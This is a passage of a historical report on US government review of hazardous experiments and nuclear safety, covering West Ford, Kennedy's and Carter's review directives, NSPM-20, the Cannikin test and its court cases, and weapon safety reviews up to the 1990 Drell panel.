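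By June the committee had reversed itself. Barentine writes that the board's chairman, Lloyd Berkner, had pressured individual members for reasons more political than scientific. Berkner believed that the military would launch the needles whatever astronomers said, so astronomers would have more influence if they cooperated. He may have been right, but a review is a weak check when its members expect to be overruled. Secrecy also hampered the reviewers. In April 1961 the Harvard astronomer William Liller published estimates of the belt's effect on optical astronomy, but warned that he could not check two crucial numbers because details of the orbit and the dispenser were still classified.

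Cooperation did bring results. The Air Force changed its requirements for the rocket, which would have put the needles in an orbit where they might have stayed for more than 20 years instead of about seven. A second committee of the board, under the radio astronomer John Findlay, urged a delay until a rocket could reach the intended orbit. The launch, expected in May 1961, did not take place until October. In August the White House promised to plan no further launches of needles until scientists, including foreign ones, had evaluated the first.

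This did not satisfy the International Astronomical Union, which resolved later that month that "no group has the right" to alter the Earth's environment significantly unless other countries had fully studied the change and agreed to it. The United States went ahead anyway. The first batch failed to disperse, but a second launch in May 1963 formed a belt, and Findlay's committee concluded that the belt had not harmed astronomy.

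Most of the astronomers had worried less about this test than about what might follow it. Allan Sandage and Charles Kowal of the Palomar Observatory calculated that a belt with 100 times as much copper would at first be four times brighter than the natural night sky. Some astronomers had wanted to oppose even a harmless first test, because if it succeeded, the military might want a full system too much to listen to them. Most preferred to wait for measurements. The disagreement was never settled, because communications satellites made the needles unnecessary.

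### Where the rule came from

Kennedy's rule, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), mentions atmospheric nuclear tests as an example but does not name a particular test or project or state what prompted the rule. The link to these disputes is therefore circumstantial.

The case that West Ford prompted the rule is fairly good. The rule covers experiments that could lead to "domestic or foreign allegations" of harm, even if the agency in charge is confident they would be unfounded. That describes West Ford almost exactly, and Kennedy signed the rule about three weeks before the project's second launch. A copy survives in his files on space activities. The rule made his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mainly responsible for reviewing experiments, and Wiesner had handled the astronomers' complaints about West Ford. Edward Purcell, a physicist on one of Wiesner's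 panels, had also argued that West Ford's most significant result might be the precedent of letting the world's scientists examine an experiment a year ahead.

Starfish Prime is the obvious reason the rule mentions nuclear tests. At least one member of the public had already connected the two projects. In a letter printed in The Harvard Crimson's *The Mail* in October 1962, Paul Chernoff complained that in both cases the government had relied mainly on scientists associated with the military. This was only one reader's opinion, but the rule could almost have been a reply to it. Argus was probably a lesser grievance because it had happened under another president, though a 1961 editorial in *Science* had cited it as the wrong way to run such an experiment.

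### What agencies had to do

The rule applied to large experiments in science or technology that might have "significant or protracted effects" on living things or their physical surroundings. The clause on allegations was clever because an agency that has convinced itself there is no danger will not report one, but it can usually tell when other people will complain. Compton had used his confidence in Fermi's figures as a reason not to ask Hutchins, which Kennedy's rule would not have allowed.

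The head of the agency had to notify the science adviser of an experiment early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel it. The agency also had to write a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible direct and indirect effects. The adviser then checked whether the agency had properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible harm, and recommended a decision to the president. If he thought he had too little information, he could ask the agency for more studies or undertake an independent one. Any experiment that might have significant or protracted adverse effects needed the president's approval.

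For experiments with major national security implications, the agency had to send its evaluation to the national security adviser as well as the science adviser. The national security adviser decided, case by case, how to review the experiment.

Once the president had approved an experiment, the government was supposed to explain it to the public early and widely, as far as national security allowed. If the harm might reach beyond the United States, the government could, but did not have to, consult the National Academy of Sciences and, where appropriate, international bodies. The government still made the final decision.

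### How much it would have changed

The rule nearly separated estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. The agency and the science adviser would say what might happen, and an elected president would decide whether to run the risk. If the rule had existed in 1945, someone would have had to warn the White House in writing before Trinity that the test might ignite the atmosphere. The power to order an independent study might have helped before Castle Bravo, when the task force dismissed the question of fallout from the top of the cloud as academic. That power would probably have made less difference to Starfish Prime, because an independent study would have had to draw on the same few experts.

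The science adviser was outside the sponsoring agency but not fully independent, because both he and the agency answered to the president. Advisers can become as attached to an experiment as generals can. Wiesner also chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose chairman in 1958 had convened the group that recommended Argus.

The rule gave Congress no role. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy still had a separate legal right to hear about the commission's nuclear tests, but legislators had no right under the rule to hear about a project like West Ford. The memorandum was classified as confidential, so an outsider could not have known that an agency was breaking it. It also did not define how large a risk was too large.

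The rule's most serious weakness was its separate route for national security experiments. Argus and Starfish Prime would have gone through it, as would most of the experiments that anyone had reason to fear. The rule set no minimum standard for the review, so the national security adviser could have arranged a thorough one or a brief one.

By November 1963, some nuclear tests had their own approval procedure. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Another Kennedy memorandum, number 269, created a committee to review American tests that might lead to accusations of breaking the treaty. *Procedures for Approval of Certain Nuclear Tests* (Kirkpatrick, 1963), a memo to Central Intelligence Agency staff, lists what sponsors had to study, including the spread of radioactive debris and effects on the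 atmosphere, as well as the chance that other countries would detect the test and the publicity it might receive.

Consulting other countries became compulsory only for activities in space. In March 1962 the American delegation to a United Nations committee had refused to accept foreign consultation and approval as a condition of American space activities. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 nevertheless requires a country to consult others before an experiment if it has reason to believe the experiment would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful activities in space, though those countries cannot veto the experiment. Barentine traces this provision to the astronomers' objections. The White House had promised in its 1961 policy on West Ford to guard against "harmful interference", but this was already a standard term in radio regulation.

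### Carter's revision

On 14 December 1977 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, issued Presidential Directive 25, which replaced Kennedy's rule and reused much of its wording. *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) reprints the directive in full.

In some ways the directive was stronger. The science adviser's office, by then the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had to consult the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality. Agencies had to notify the secretary of state if they expected effects in foreign countries. They also had to prepare an environmental impact statement for any major federal action that significantly affected the human environment, as the National Environmental Policy Act already required. Opponents of the 1971 nuclear test on Amchitka Island had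 relied on that law in court.

But the directive also raised the threshold for involving the president. Kennedy had required his own approval for any experiment that might have "significant or protracted" adverse effects. Carter's directive required presidential approval only if the effects might be "particularly serious or protracted". The head of the agency running the project could approve an experiment whose possible effects were serious but below that threshold, taking advice from other agencies "in appropriate cases".

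It also weakened the review of secret work. An agency planning an experiment with major national security implications now had to notify only the national security adviser. The science adviser, who would have received the evaluation under Kennedy's rule, might never hear of the experiment, and Congress still had no role.

### Plutonium on rockets

One paragraph of the directive set up a separate procedure for launching radioactive material, and this part of the system has left by far the clearest record. Where sunlight is too weak for solar panels, a spacecraft can get electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238. Unlike the plutonium used in bombs, it cannot explode, but fine particles of it are dangerous to inhale. In 1964 a Navy satellite failed to reach orbit, and its generator burned up in the atmosphere as designed, releasing almost a kilogram of plutonium. Engineers then redesigned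 the generators to survive reentry. Two later missions, including Apollo 13, failed without releasing detectable plutonium.

Carter's directive required presidential approval for any spacecraft carrying more than 20 curies of the most toxic materials (about a gram of plutonium-238). The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy could give approval on the president's behalf. Buenconsejo and colleagues describe four stages of review. NASA wrote the environmental impact statement, and the Department of Energy wrote a safety analysis that modelled many kinds of launch failure and re-entry. An interagency panel whose members did not work on the mission then evaluated the safety analysis, and the White House made the decision.

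Cassini, which NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997, carried 33 kilograms of plutonium-238. Protesters sued to stop the launch and lost (Ambrose, 2019, *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*). Unlike people outside the government before Argus, they knew about the launch in time to object.

The reviews took 6.5 years on average and cost about $40 million each, including emergency planning. Buenconsejo and colleagues found that the reviews sometimes led to safer designs, but that without a standard for acceptable risk, analysts continued until the money ran out. The White House received the results so late that its approval had become "a functional formality". The Office of Science and Technology Policy commissioned the study to find a faster and cheaper process, so a finding of waste suited its purpose. The finding about White House approval is more persuasive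 because it reflected poorly on the White House itself.

### Numbers for acceptable risk

President Trump changed the procedure on 20 August 2019. The White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), known as NSPM-20, supplies what Kennedy's rule had lacked, a statement of how much risk is acceptable. It gives a maximum probability for accidents that expose any member of the public to a given dose of radiation:

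| Dose to any member of the public | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| 25 millirem to 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

Natural background radiation gives the average American about 0.3 rem a year, so 25 rem is roughly 80 years' worth at once.

Launches fall into three tiers, which determine who can approve them. The head of the sponsoring agency can approve launches in the lower two tiers, though the second requires a review by a board from several agencies. The third tier requires the president's authorisation. It covers launches with at least a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem, and those carrying a reactor that uses fuel other than low-enriched uranium. A launch with a one-in-500,000 chance of such an exposure would comfortably meet the safety guideline but still need the president's authorisation.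 For civilian missions, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy can again give it.

This is a better division of labour than most of the earlier cases had. The president decides publicly and in advance what risk is acceptable, and engineers then estimate whether a particular launch is within the limits. But agencies need only "seek to ensure" that they meet the limits, "as appropriate". The limits also apply to the chance that at least one person receives a dose, so an accident that exposes one person counts the same as one that exposes a million. The safety report has to state how many people might receive more than 5 rem, which would be the most important number in the report for a catastrophic risk, but that number does not determine who makes the decision.

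The new board is also weaker than Kennedy's science adviser in that it can point out gaps in an agency's analysis but is not tasked with doing its own. When national security requires it, the head of the sponsoring agency may restrict which board members take part, after consulting the national security adviser. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also send their requests for the president's authorisation through the national security adviser instead of the science office.

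### What remains in force

NSPM-20 replaced only the paragraph of Carter's directive on nuclear launches. It left the other eight paragraphs in place, including the general rule on dangerous experiments. A White House policy of December 2020 still treated NSPM-20 as the current launch procedure. It is less certain that Carter's directive and NSPM-20 both remain in force in late 2026, because a president can replace either without a vote in Congress.

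If the general rule is still in force, it covers large experiments with a dangerous technology but not the decision to build the technology. An agency planning a secret experiment would have to tell the national security adviser, and would need the president's approval if the harm might be particularly serious or protracted. It would not have to tell any scientists outside the project.

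## The Cannikin underground test of 1971: Congress and the courts seek secret reports

Kennedy's 1963 rule kept the review of dangerous experiments inside the executive branch. In 1971 members of Congress and a coalition of environmental groups sought the conclusions of one such review, which covered Cannikin, the largest underground nuclear explosion the United States has set off. They received some of the conclusions in the last week before the explosion, and a divided Supreme Court then refused to stop the test.

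Cannikin was a test of the warhead for Spartan, an interceptor missile in the defence system that Laird had defended before the Senate in 1969. Spartan was supposed to destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere with X-rays. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cannikin D+30 Day Report* (1972), it became clear in 1966 that the Nevada test site would not be adequate for such a large warhead. The commission turned to Amchitka, one of Alaska's Aleutian Islands. In October 1969 it exploded a bomb of about one megaton there, in a test called Milrow, to help predict the effects of a larger one. Cannikin would explode at the bottom of a shaft more than a mile deep, with a yield of about five megatons, a third of Castle Bravo's.

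Opponents feared that the shock would set off a much larger natural earthquake, that the explosion or the earthquake would cause a tsunami, and that radioactive water would leak into the sea. A leak would have done mostly local harm, but a tsunami could have crossed the Pacific to Hawaii. These worries had come up before. According to the Congressional Record, a speaker presenting Alaska's case to a Senate subcommittee pointed out that a White House panel of scientists had met as early as November 1968 to review the safety of underground tests.

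### Two assessments

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission had to publish its own view of these dangers in an environmental impact statement. It circulated a draft in 1970 and issued the final version, *Environmental Statement Cannikin*, on 21 June 1971. Relying partly on a panel of scientists and engineers who were its own consultants, the commission expected no significant harm from earthquakes. It thought the explosion could trigger a natural earthquake only if one was already imminent very near the site, and it considered a damaging tsunami even less likely. It estimated that radioactive water would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea.

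The government was also conducting a secret assessment. In June 1969 Nixon had ordered a committee of the National Security Council to review the underground test programme each year, along with individual tests. John Irwin, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee, and his covering memorandum to the president on Cannikin is dated 17 July 1971. The U.S. Supreme Court later listed the ten documents in the file. Some came from the commission and one from a defence committee under Henry Kissinger, which had met about Cannikin in May, according to the Nixon Library's *Resources for Amchitka* (2023). Others came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, and its Office of Science and Technology, none of which built weapons.

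Russell Train, who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, was much less confident than the commission. Justice William Douglas compared the two assessments in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's eventual order. Train explained that great earthquakes, of magnitude 8 or more, seemed to result from the cumulative effect of smaller shocks. Cannikin would register about 7, so it might push a fault past its threshold. It would also raise the pressure of underground fluid, as had pumping waste water deep underground near Denver, which had already caused a series of earthquakes along a dormant fault. Train acknowledged that earlier large earthquakes near Amchitka had not caused destructive tsunamis, but wrote that nobody could yet calculate the probability of one after the explosion.

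The widest disagreement was about radioactive water. Using calculations by the US Geological Survey, Train thought that water with perhaps 100,000 times the permitted level of radioactivity might reach the sea within ten years. That was about a hundred times the concentration in the commission's own estimate for a bad case. Train did not predict a disaster, but he reported that competent scientists disagreed and that some of the probabilities were unknown. Someone who read only the public statement would not have learned either fact.

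How many agencies opposed the test outright is harder to establish. A Washington newspaper reported in late July that the president had received conflicting recommendations. David Sive, the environmental groups' lawyer, later said that both Train's council and the EPA had advised against the test, but he had not seen the letter from the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus.

The Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) judged the secret review "more probing and critical" than the public one. In this respect Nixon was far better informed than Truman had been before Trinity, because his own officials had put their doubts in writing, but Congress and the people of Alaska had only the commission's version.

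### Congress makes the president decide

Both houses debated removing the money for Cannikin that summer. The money was part of a single $848.1 million budget line for weapons, and for a time most members could not learn what the bomb was for. According to Sive, the commission revealed that it was the Spartan warhead only after running into political trouble during the debate.

The House defeated an amendment to block the test. In the Senate, John Pastore, a leading member of the joint committee on atomic energy, proposed a compromise that became law on 5 October. Under it, the commission could not spend the money on a test at Amchitka "unless the President gives his direct approval". Pastore argued that every department with a view could take it to the White House, where the president would decide.

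This made one elected official plainly responsible for accepting the risk, which nobody had been for Trinity. But it gave Nixon no new power, since he could almost certainly have cancelled the test anyway, and his own 1969 order already required such tests to come to him for review. Congress could have made the funding conditional on seeing the secret reports, but it did not. Nixon approved the test on 27 October. Time reported that he had not expected to have to make the decision.

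### The environmental suit

Eight environmental groups had sued the commission in July, arguing mainly that its environmental statement was inadequate. Judge George Hart ruled for the government at the end of August without a trial or a written opinion, and cut off the groups' attempts to obtain documents.

On 5 October, the same day the funding condition became law, an appeals court reversed the trial judge. It held that an environmental statement must disclose responsible scientific opinion that disagrees with the agency, though the commission did not have to accept the opposing views or set them out at length. The judges also rejected the government's argument that Congress had approved the statement by voting to fund the test.

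If the secret reports contained serious objections that the commission had omitted, the test was probably illegal. The government refused to hand them over, claiming that the president was entitled to confidential advice. On 28 October the appeals court decided that Hart could at least read them in private, because an absolute right to withhold documents would allow officials to conceal fraud or corruption. But it declined to delay the test, saying that it knew too little about the national security issues to weigh them against the legal ones.

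Hart released some of the reports on 1 November, including Train's, and withheld others, including Ruckelshaus's. He ruled that the commission had complied with the law because it had at least "alluded to" every hazard in the documents. He also ruled that he could not forbid a presidential decision. Two days later the appeals court found "a substantial question" about whether the test was legal, but thought it had too little time to resolve the technical issues before the explosion.

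By then nobody could recover the bomb. The Canadian government, which had protested against the test, conceded this, according to the newspaper report *Nixon Authorizes Amchitka Nuclear Test*. Crews had started lowering the bomb into the shaft on 13 October and plugging the shaft on 27 October, the day the appeals court heard arguments about the documents. On 2 November, a judge dismissed a separate suit that the Aleut League had brought in Alaska.

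Sive blamed the commission for the lack of time, because it had issued its final statement only four months before the test and then fought the release of the reports for weeks. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold answered for the government that the draft had been public for nearly a year before the final statement. This was true, but the draft could not have included the objections that officials wrote later and kept secret.

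### Three hours on a Saturday

The Supreme Court heard the case at 9:30 on the morning of the test, Saturday 6 November, with two of its nine seats vacant. The transcript, the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc., et al. v. James R. Schlesinger* (1971), shows how little time the justices had. At 12:30 the crew would have to start shutting off the pumps that kept the device in working order, and after that they could only explode it at five o'clock or abandon it. Solicitor General Griswold had joined the case at three the previous afternoon.

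Sive asked the justices only for enough time to establish whether the commission had given the public and the rest of the government the information the law required. Nobody asked the justices to estimate the chance of an earthquake, and Sive agreed with one of them that weighing the environmental harm was not the court's job.

Griswold replied that the law did not require an environmental statement to be right or to cover every objection. He said Train and the others had written their reports for Irwin's committee, so the reports were not part of the commission's statement. He also argued that Congress had given the decision to the president, whose approval would have been enough even if the commission had published no statement. Pastore's condition that the president approve the test looked like an additional requirement, and the appeals court had read it that way. The government was now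 using it as a reason to ignore the requirement for an environmental statement.

A delay would also have had drawbacks. Griswold told the justices that bad weather would rule out a test for at least three days, that the chance of a malfunction would grow rapidly, and that the government might lose a year. He pointed out that a six-megaton underground explosion "on the other side of the world" the previous autumn had caused no great outcry.

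The court voted four to three against stopping the test. The majority gave no reasons, though the Environmental Law Reporter described lack of time as the most likely one. Douglas, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall would have halted the test until the court could consider the case properly.

A different vote might not have stopped the test. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recorded in a diary entry reproduced in the Nixon Library's *November 7, 1971* that the president thought he would have gone ahead even if the court had ruled against him, though it would have put him "in a tough spot". Nixon had already won by then, so this was easy to say. Still, the court could not have enforced an order itself and would have depended on officials to obey it over the president's objection.

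### What a harmless explosion proves

The bomb exploded on schedule and worked as designed. The shock measured 6.8 on one seismic scale, close to what the commission had expected. A month later the commission reported no large earthquake, no measurable tsunami and no release of radioactivity. The most distant damage complaint, about cracked plaster, came from Santa Rosa, California, more than 2,400 miles away. The commission reasonably attributed the cracks to local causes.

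Three days after the test, Nixon defended his decision by saying that without an adequate defence "we won't have any environment to protect" (*Remarks at a "Salute to the President" Dinner in Chicago, Illinois*, 1971).

The commission's forecasters deserve credit for predicting the size of the shock. But the absence of a disaster in one test, like the absence of a tsunami after Mike, is little evidence of how likely a disaster was. Suppose the commission put the chance of a damaging earthquake or tsunami at 1 in 10,000 and its critics put it at 1 in 10. Both sides would have expected no disaster, the commission with 99.99 per cent confidence and the critics with 90 per cent. Someone who found the two estimates equally credible before the test should favour the commission's afterwards by only about 53 to 47. Yet most people would have found a risk of 1 in 10 far too high, though they might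 have accepted 1 in 10,000.

The result a month after the test also had no bearing on the largest disagreement between Train and the commission, which was about what the groundwater would do years, decades or centuries later.

A decision is better judged by what the decision-maker knew and how he weighed it than by its outcome. In the commission's favour, it had tried a smaller explosion first, and its chairman, James Schlesinger, was confident enough to bring his family to Amchitka for the test, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Nixon had access to the objections, though it is not clear how closely he read them. The value of the warhead was also uncertain. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that sharply limited missile defences, so Spartan mattered much less than its supporters had hoped. Neither the treaty nor the absence of a tsunami is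 enough to settle whether the decision was sound. But Nixon was already hoping to negotiate such limits, so that possibility should have counted in the decision.

### *EPA v. Mink*

Two days after the newspaper story about conflicting recommendations, Representative Patsy Mink of Hawaii telegraphed Nixon to ask for the reports. When he refused, she and 32 colleagues sued under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which lets anyone request government records but exempts nine kinds. The trial court dismissed their claim that they were entitled to the reports as members of Congress, and no higher court ruled on that point, so they continued the suit with the same rights as any other citizen.

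An appeals court sided with them in October 1971. It told the trial judge to read the documents privately and separate what was really secret from what was not. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Mink v. EPA* (1971) summarises the ruling as "Secrecy by association is not favored." The government conceded, for example, that Train's letter was top secret only because it was going to be attached to Irwin's report.

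In January 1973, more than a year after the explosion, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The act exempted anything an executive order required to be kept secret for defence or foreign policy. Justice Byron White, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that once officials had classified a document under such an order, a judge could not examine it to check whether they were right to classify it. Judges therefore could not review six of the nine disputed documents. They could inspect the other three, which were unclassified, but the government should first have a chance to justify withholding them in some other way.

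Justice Potter Stewart joined the majority but clearly disliked the result. He thought a nuclear test that had divided the executive branch called for the fullest possible disclosure. He blamed Congress for writing an exemption that left no way to challenge a decision to classify a document, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt" that decision might be.

Congress changed the law the following year, overriding President Ford's veto. The Justice Department's *FOIA Supreme Court History* (1985) acknowledges that the amendments effectively overruled *Mink* by letting judges read classified documents in private. A judge can now examine whether officials classified a document properly, but this is a narrower question than whether the public ought to know about a danger, because a report can describe a serious danger and still be properly classified.

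Mink could sue only because the government had announced the test and a newspaper had found out about the review. If the test had been secret, like Argus, she would not have known what records to request, even under the amended law.

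## Independent safety review inside the nuclear weapons programme

Cannikin was a public event, but outsiders had much less information about how nuclear weapons were stored, moved and flown from day to day. Only people with security clearances could find a dangerous flaw in a warhead, and they then had to persuade someone with the authority to fix it.

### An explosion that nobody ordered

A nuclear weapon has to work if the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. In most designs, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds a plutonium core called the pit. Detonators normally set off the shell at several points at once, which crushes the pit evenly and starts a chain reaction. In a crash or fire, stray electricity might trigger the detonators, or heat or impact might set off the explosive at a single point. In a well-designed weapon, a single-point detonation scatters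 plutonium but causes no nuclear explosion.

In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, only one switch, which stayed in its off position, prevented a full nuclear explosion. Switches of that type had moved accidentally in about thirty other incidents. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in January 1968 set off conventional explosive in a total of six bombs and spread plutonium over the surrounding areas. Fred Iklé, a former senior Pentagon official, believed that a nuclear explosion at Thule, a vital air base, would have brought the United States very close to accidental war. An accident with one weapon could therefore be a catastrophic risk even if the blast was local.

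Soon after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the AEC, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them from two messages he sent in March and April 1968:

| Situation | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
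| Accident, such as a fire or crash | 1 in a million per weapon exposed |
| Conventional explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

Walske decided in secret how much risk to accept, a decision the White House made publicly for nuclear-powered spacecraft in 2019. He set no limit on the risk of scattering plutonium.

Earlier requirements had often specified a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental explosion without saying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. William Stevens, who became Sandia's first head of nuclear safety in 1968, pointed out that a per-weapon limit would give an arsenal of 10,000 weapons about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion. Walske's limit for normal storage cuts this to 1 in 100,000. The total risk from accidents depends on how many occur. Between 1950 and 1968, American forces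 had accidents or lesser incidents involving more than a thousand weapons. If all of these had been severe and every weapon had just met the new limit for accidents, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 1,000.

Nobody can test such small probabilities directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fire has less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a weapon, engineers would have to burn about three million weapons without a nuclear explosion. By the time Stevens took over, accidents had exposed 23 weapons to fire without causing a nuclear explosion. At the same confidence level, that record rules out only probabilities above about 12 per cent.

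Engineers calculate the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation from how likely the weapon's parts are to fail. In 1972 Sandia developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety. A barrier isolates the electrical parts that fire the weapon, and power can get through only if two switches, called strong links, both close. One responds to a coded signal from the operator, the other to a motion that occurs only in flight, such as a particular spin or trajectory. The weapon also needs a part called a weak link to explode, and in a fire this part fails before the strong links do. Tests suggested that each strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so both would fail in fewer than one in a million.

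The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 defeated both links, the risk would be a hundred times the limit, however reliable each link was alone. The physicists who reviewed the weapons for Congress in 1990 concluded that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon met the limits. The limits still helped designers by showing that one good switch was not enough.

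### The campaign at Sandia

Sandia belonged to the AEC and later the Energy Department, but in practice its customer was the armed forces, which decided which weapons they wanted. Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that civilian custody of the weapons gave many Sandia engineers a sense of responsibility beyond cooperating with the military.

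Stan Spray led a group at Sandia that burned, crushed and baked weapon parts to see how they would fail. The group found that a charred circuit board, normally an insulator, could conduct electricity, and that melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit. The designers had relied on parts failing safely, but nobody could predict what the older weapons would do in a fire.

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. Until then he had not known about many of the accidents because he had no access to the reports. When he read them, he said, "it scared the hell out of me". He and his superior, Glenn Fowler, urged Sandia's management to press for repairing or retiring the older weapons. Some managers objected that this would take money from research and suggest Sandia had made mistakes. In April 1974 the two men briefed Major General Ernest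 Graves of the AEC, who did nothing. That autumn Fowler put the warning in writing, and the government responded by commissioning studies.

Congress's joint committee still had a legal right to know about such problems. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who worked at the White House in the early 1970s, later said he would have gone to the committee or its staff. Peurifoy and Fowler preferred to work within the system. Spray and his colleagues had briefed about 5,000 people by 1990, but a list of officials who attended at Sandia includes no elected official until January 1988.

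New weapons could not enter the stockpile without Peurifoy's signature, and he refused to sign for any that lacked the new safety devices. The first bomb with the 1972 system entered service in 1977. For weapons already in the stockpile, he could only try to persuade the armed services.

The services had reasons to resist. One estimate put the cost of modifying the Air Force's two most common bombs at $360 million, and officers expected newer weapons to replace many of the old ones anyway. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in a Navy missile warhead had worked so badly that the Navy lost almost all confidence in the warhead and had to replace every one. Officers could also point to the weapons' nuclear safety record, which Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, described to a House committee chairman in 1990 as perfect. That was true, but, as with Cannikin, it was weak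 evidence that the risk was small.

In September 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, later told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had blown the other way, the result "could probably have been worse than Chernobyl". The Pentagon had agreed in 1979 to modify some older bombs, provided the work did not interfere with buying new ones. The work began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. In 1985 a presidential task group called the delay distressing, and in 1988 a panel led by Moe found that "attention to safety has waned".

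The campaign finally made progress after Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989. Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour, and Glenn raised the problem with Energy Secretary James Watkins, who took it to Defence Secretary Dick Cheney. The main concern was SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. When energy officials tried to mention its problems in a routine report to President Bush, the Pentagon objected and delayed the report for more than three months.

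On 23 May 1990, Energy Department officials assured the Senate Armed Services Committee that all the weapons were now safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this conclusion. A Washington Post story carried by the Roanoke Times (1990) said the laboratory scientists had unanimously advised taking SRAM-A missiles off the alert bombers, advice that seemed to surprise both departments. Cheney removed the missiles in June, 22 years after Walske set the limits.

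### Three physicists report to Congress

That June the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of the arsenal. Drell, of Stanford, chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, who had helped inspect nuclear weapons in Europe for the joint committee in 1960 and had since directed Livermore and worked at the Pentagon. All three had full clearances and knew the programme, but they did not run it and they answered to Congress. Watkins promised them his department's full cooperation.

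The panel reported in December and confirmed the warning from Sandia's engineers that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter SRAM-A's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The panel thought that taking the missile off alert and keeping it in reserve was not enough, because crews would have to load it under great stress in a crisis. It was more complimentary about how officials had handled nuclear artillery shells, which they had quickly modified after finding a serious problem.

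The hardest case was the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. Each missile carried eight, arranged around its third-stage motor. The motor used a propellant that could detonate, and the warheads contained ordinary explosive instead of an "insensitive" type that could withstand much harder impacts. An accident while loading a submarine might set off the motor and then the warheads. The panel estimated that detonating the explosive in one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire.

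When officials chose this design in 1983, they judged the extra safety insignificant because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. Insensitive explosive is heavier for the same energy, so using it would have meant slightly less powerful warheads, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent.

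The panel said there was too little data to judge how well the missile met modern standards. It did not say that the W88 was unsafe, but it asked for a national review of whether to redesign the missile. It also noted that the loading danger would disappear if crews attached the warheads after putting the missile in the submarine.

The panel also reported that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than their designers had believed. Designers had long modelled such explosions in two dimensions. Three-dimensional models, which faster computers had recently made possible, revealed the greater risk. The earlier models had been too simple, like the Bravo forecasters' assumption of a narrow cloud.

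At the start of 1990, only about half the weapons in the arsenal had Sandia's detonation safety system, and a quarter had insensitive explosive. The panel wanted the detonation system in every weapon. For weapons on aircraft, it also wanted insensitive explosive and pits that could withstand a fuel fire.

Its other recommendations dealt with who checked the weapons. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the main group reviewing its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a more senior safety committee that included two-star officers, which could make an unwelcome finding risky for his career. The panel proposed:

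- **Red teams.** A joint team from the two departments would challenge the design and handling of each weapon, with no members from the weapon's own development team. Los Alamos would lead reviews of Livermore's designs, and Livermore would do the same for Los Alamos. If a dispute remained unresolved, the red team could take it to more senior officials.
- **A senior advisory committee.** A small group of experienced civilians and retired officers would report directly to the secretaries of defence and energy, and brief Congress each year.
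- **A reversed burden of proof.** The designers would have to show that a weapon was safe. A lack of evidence that it was dangerous would no longer be enough.

Rivalry between the two laboratories is a weaker check than outside review, because both depend on the same programme. The panel also accepted from the start that the United States would keep nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that the question "How safe is safe enough?" had no clear answer, and left the government to weigh the W88's extra range against the danger.

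Cheney made the removal of SRAM-A from alert permanent that December, and in 1991 the two departments issued a joint policy statement on weapons safety, as the panel had recommended. The panel deserves only part of the credit, because Cheney had acted on SRAM-A before it reported and the end of the Cold War made it much easier to give up old weapons. In September 1991 President Bush ordered the elimination of all nuclear artillery. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* says that by the mid-1990s, retiring weapons had resolved most of the panel's concerns. The Navy kept the W88, apparently with the same type of explosive. In 2012 Peurifoy wrote that every American warhead met the 1968 limits on accidental nuclear explosions, but that the Pentagon still had no numerical limit for scattering plutonium.

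### A permanent safety board

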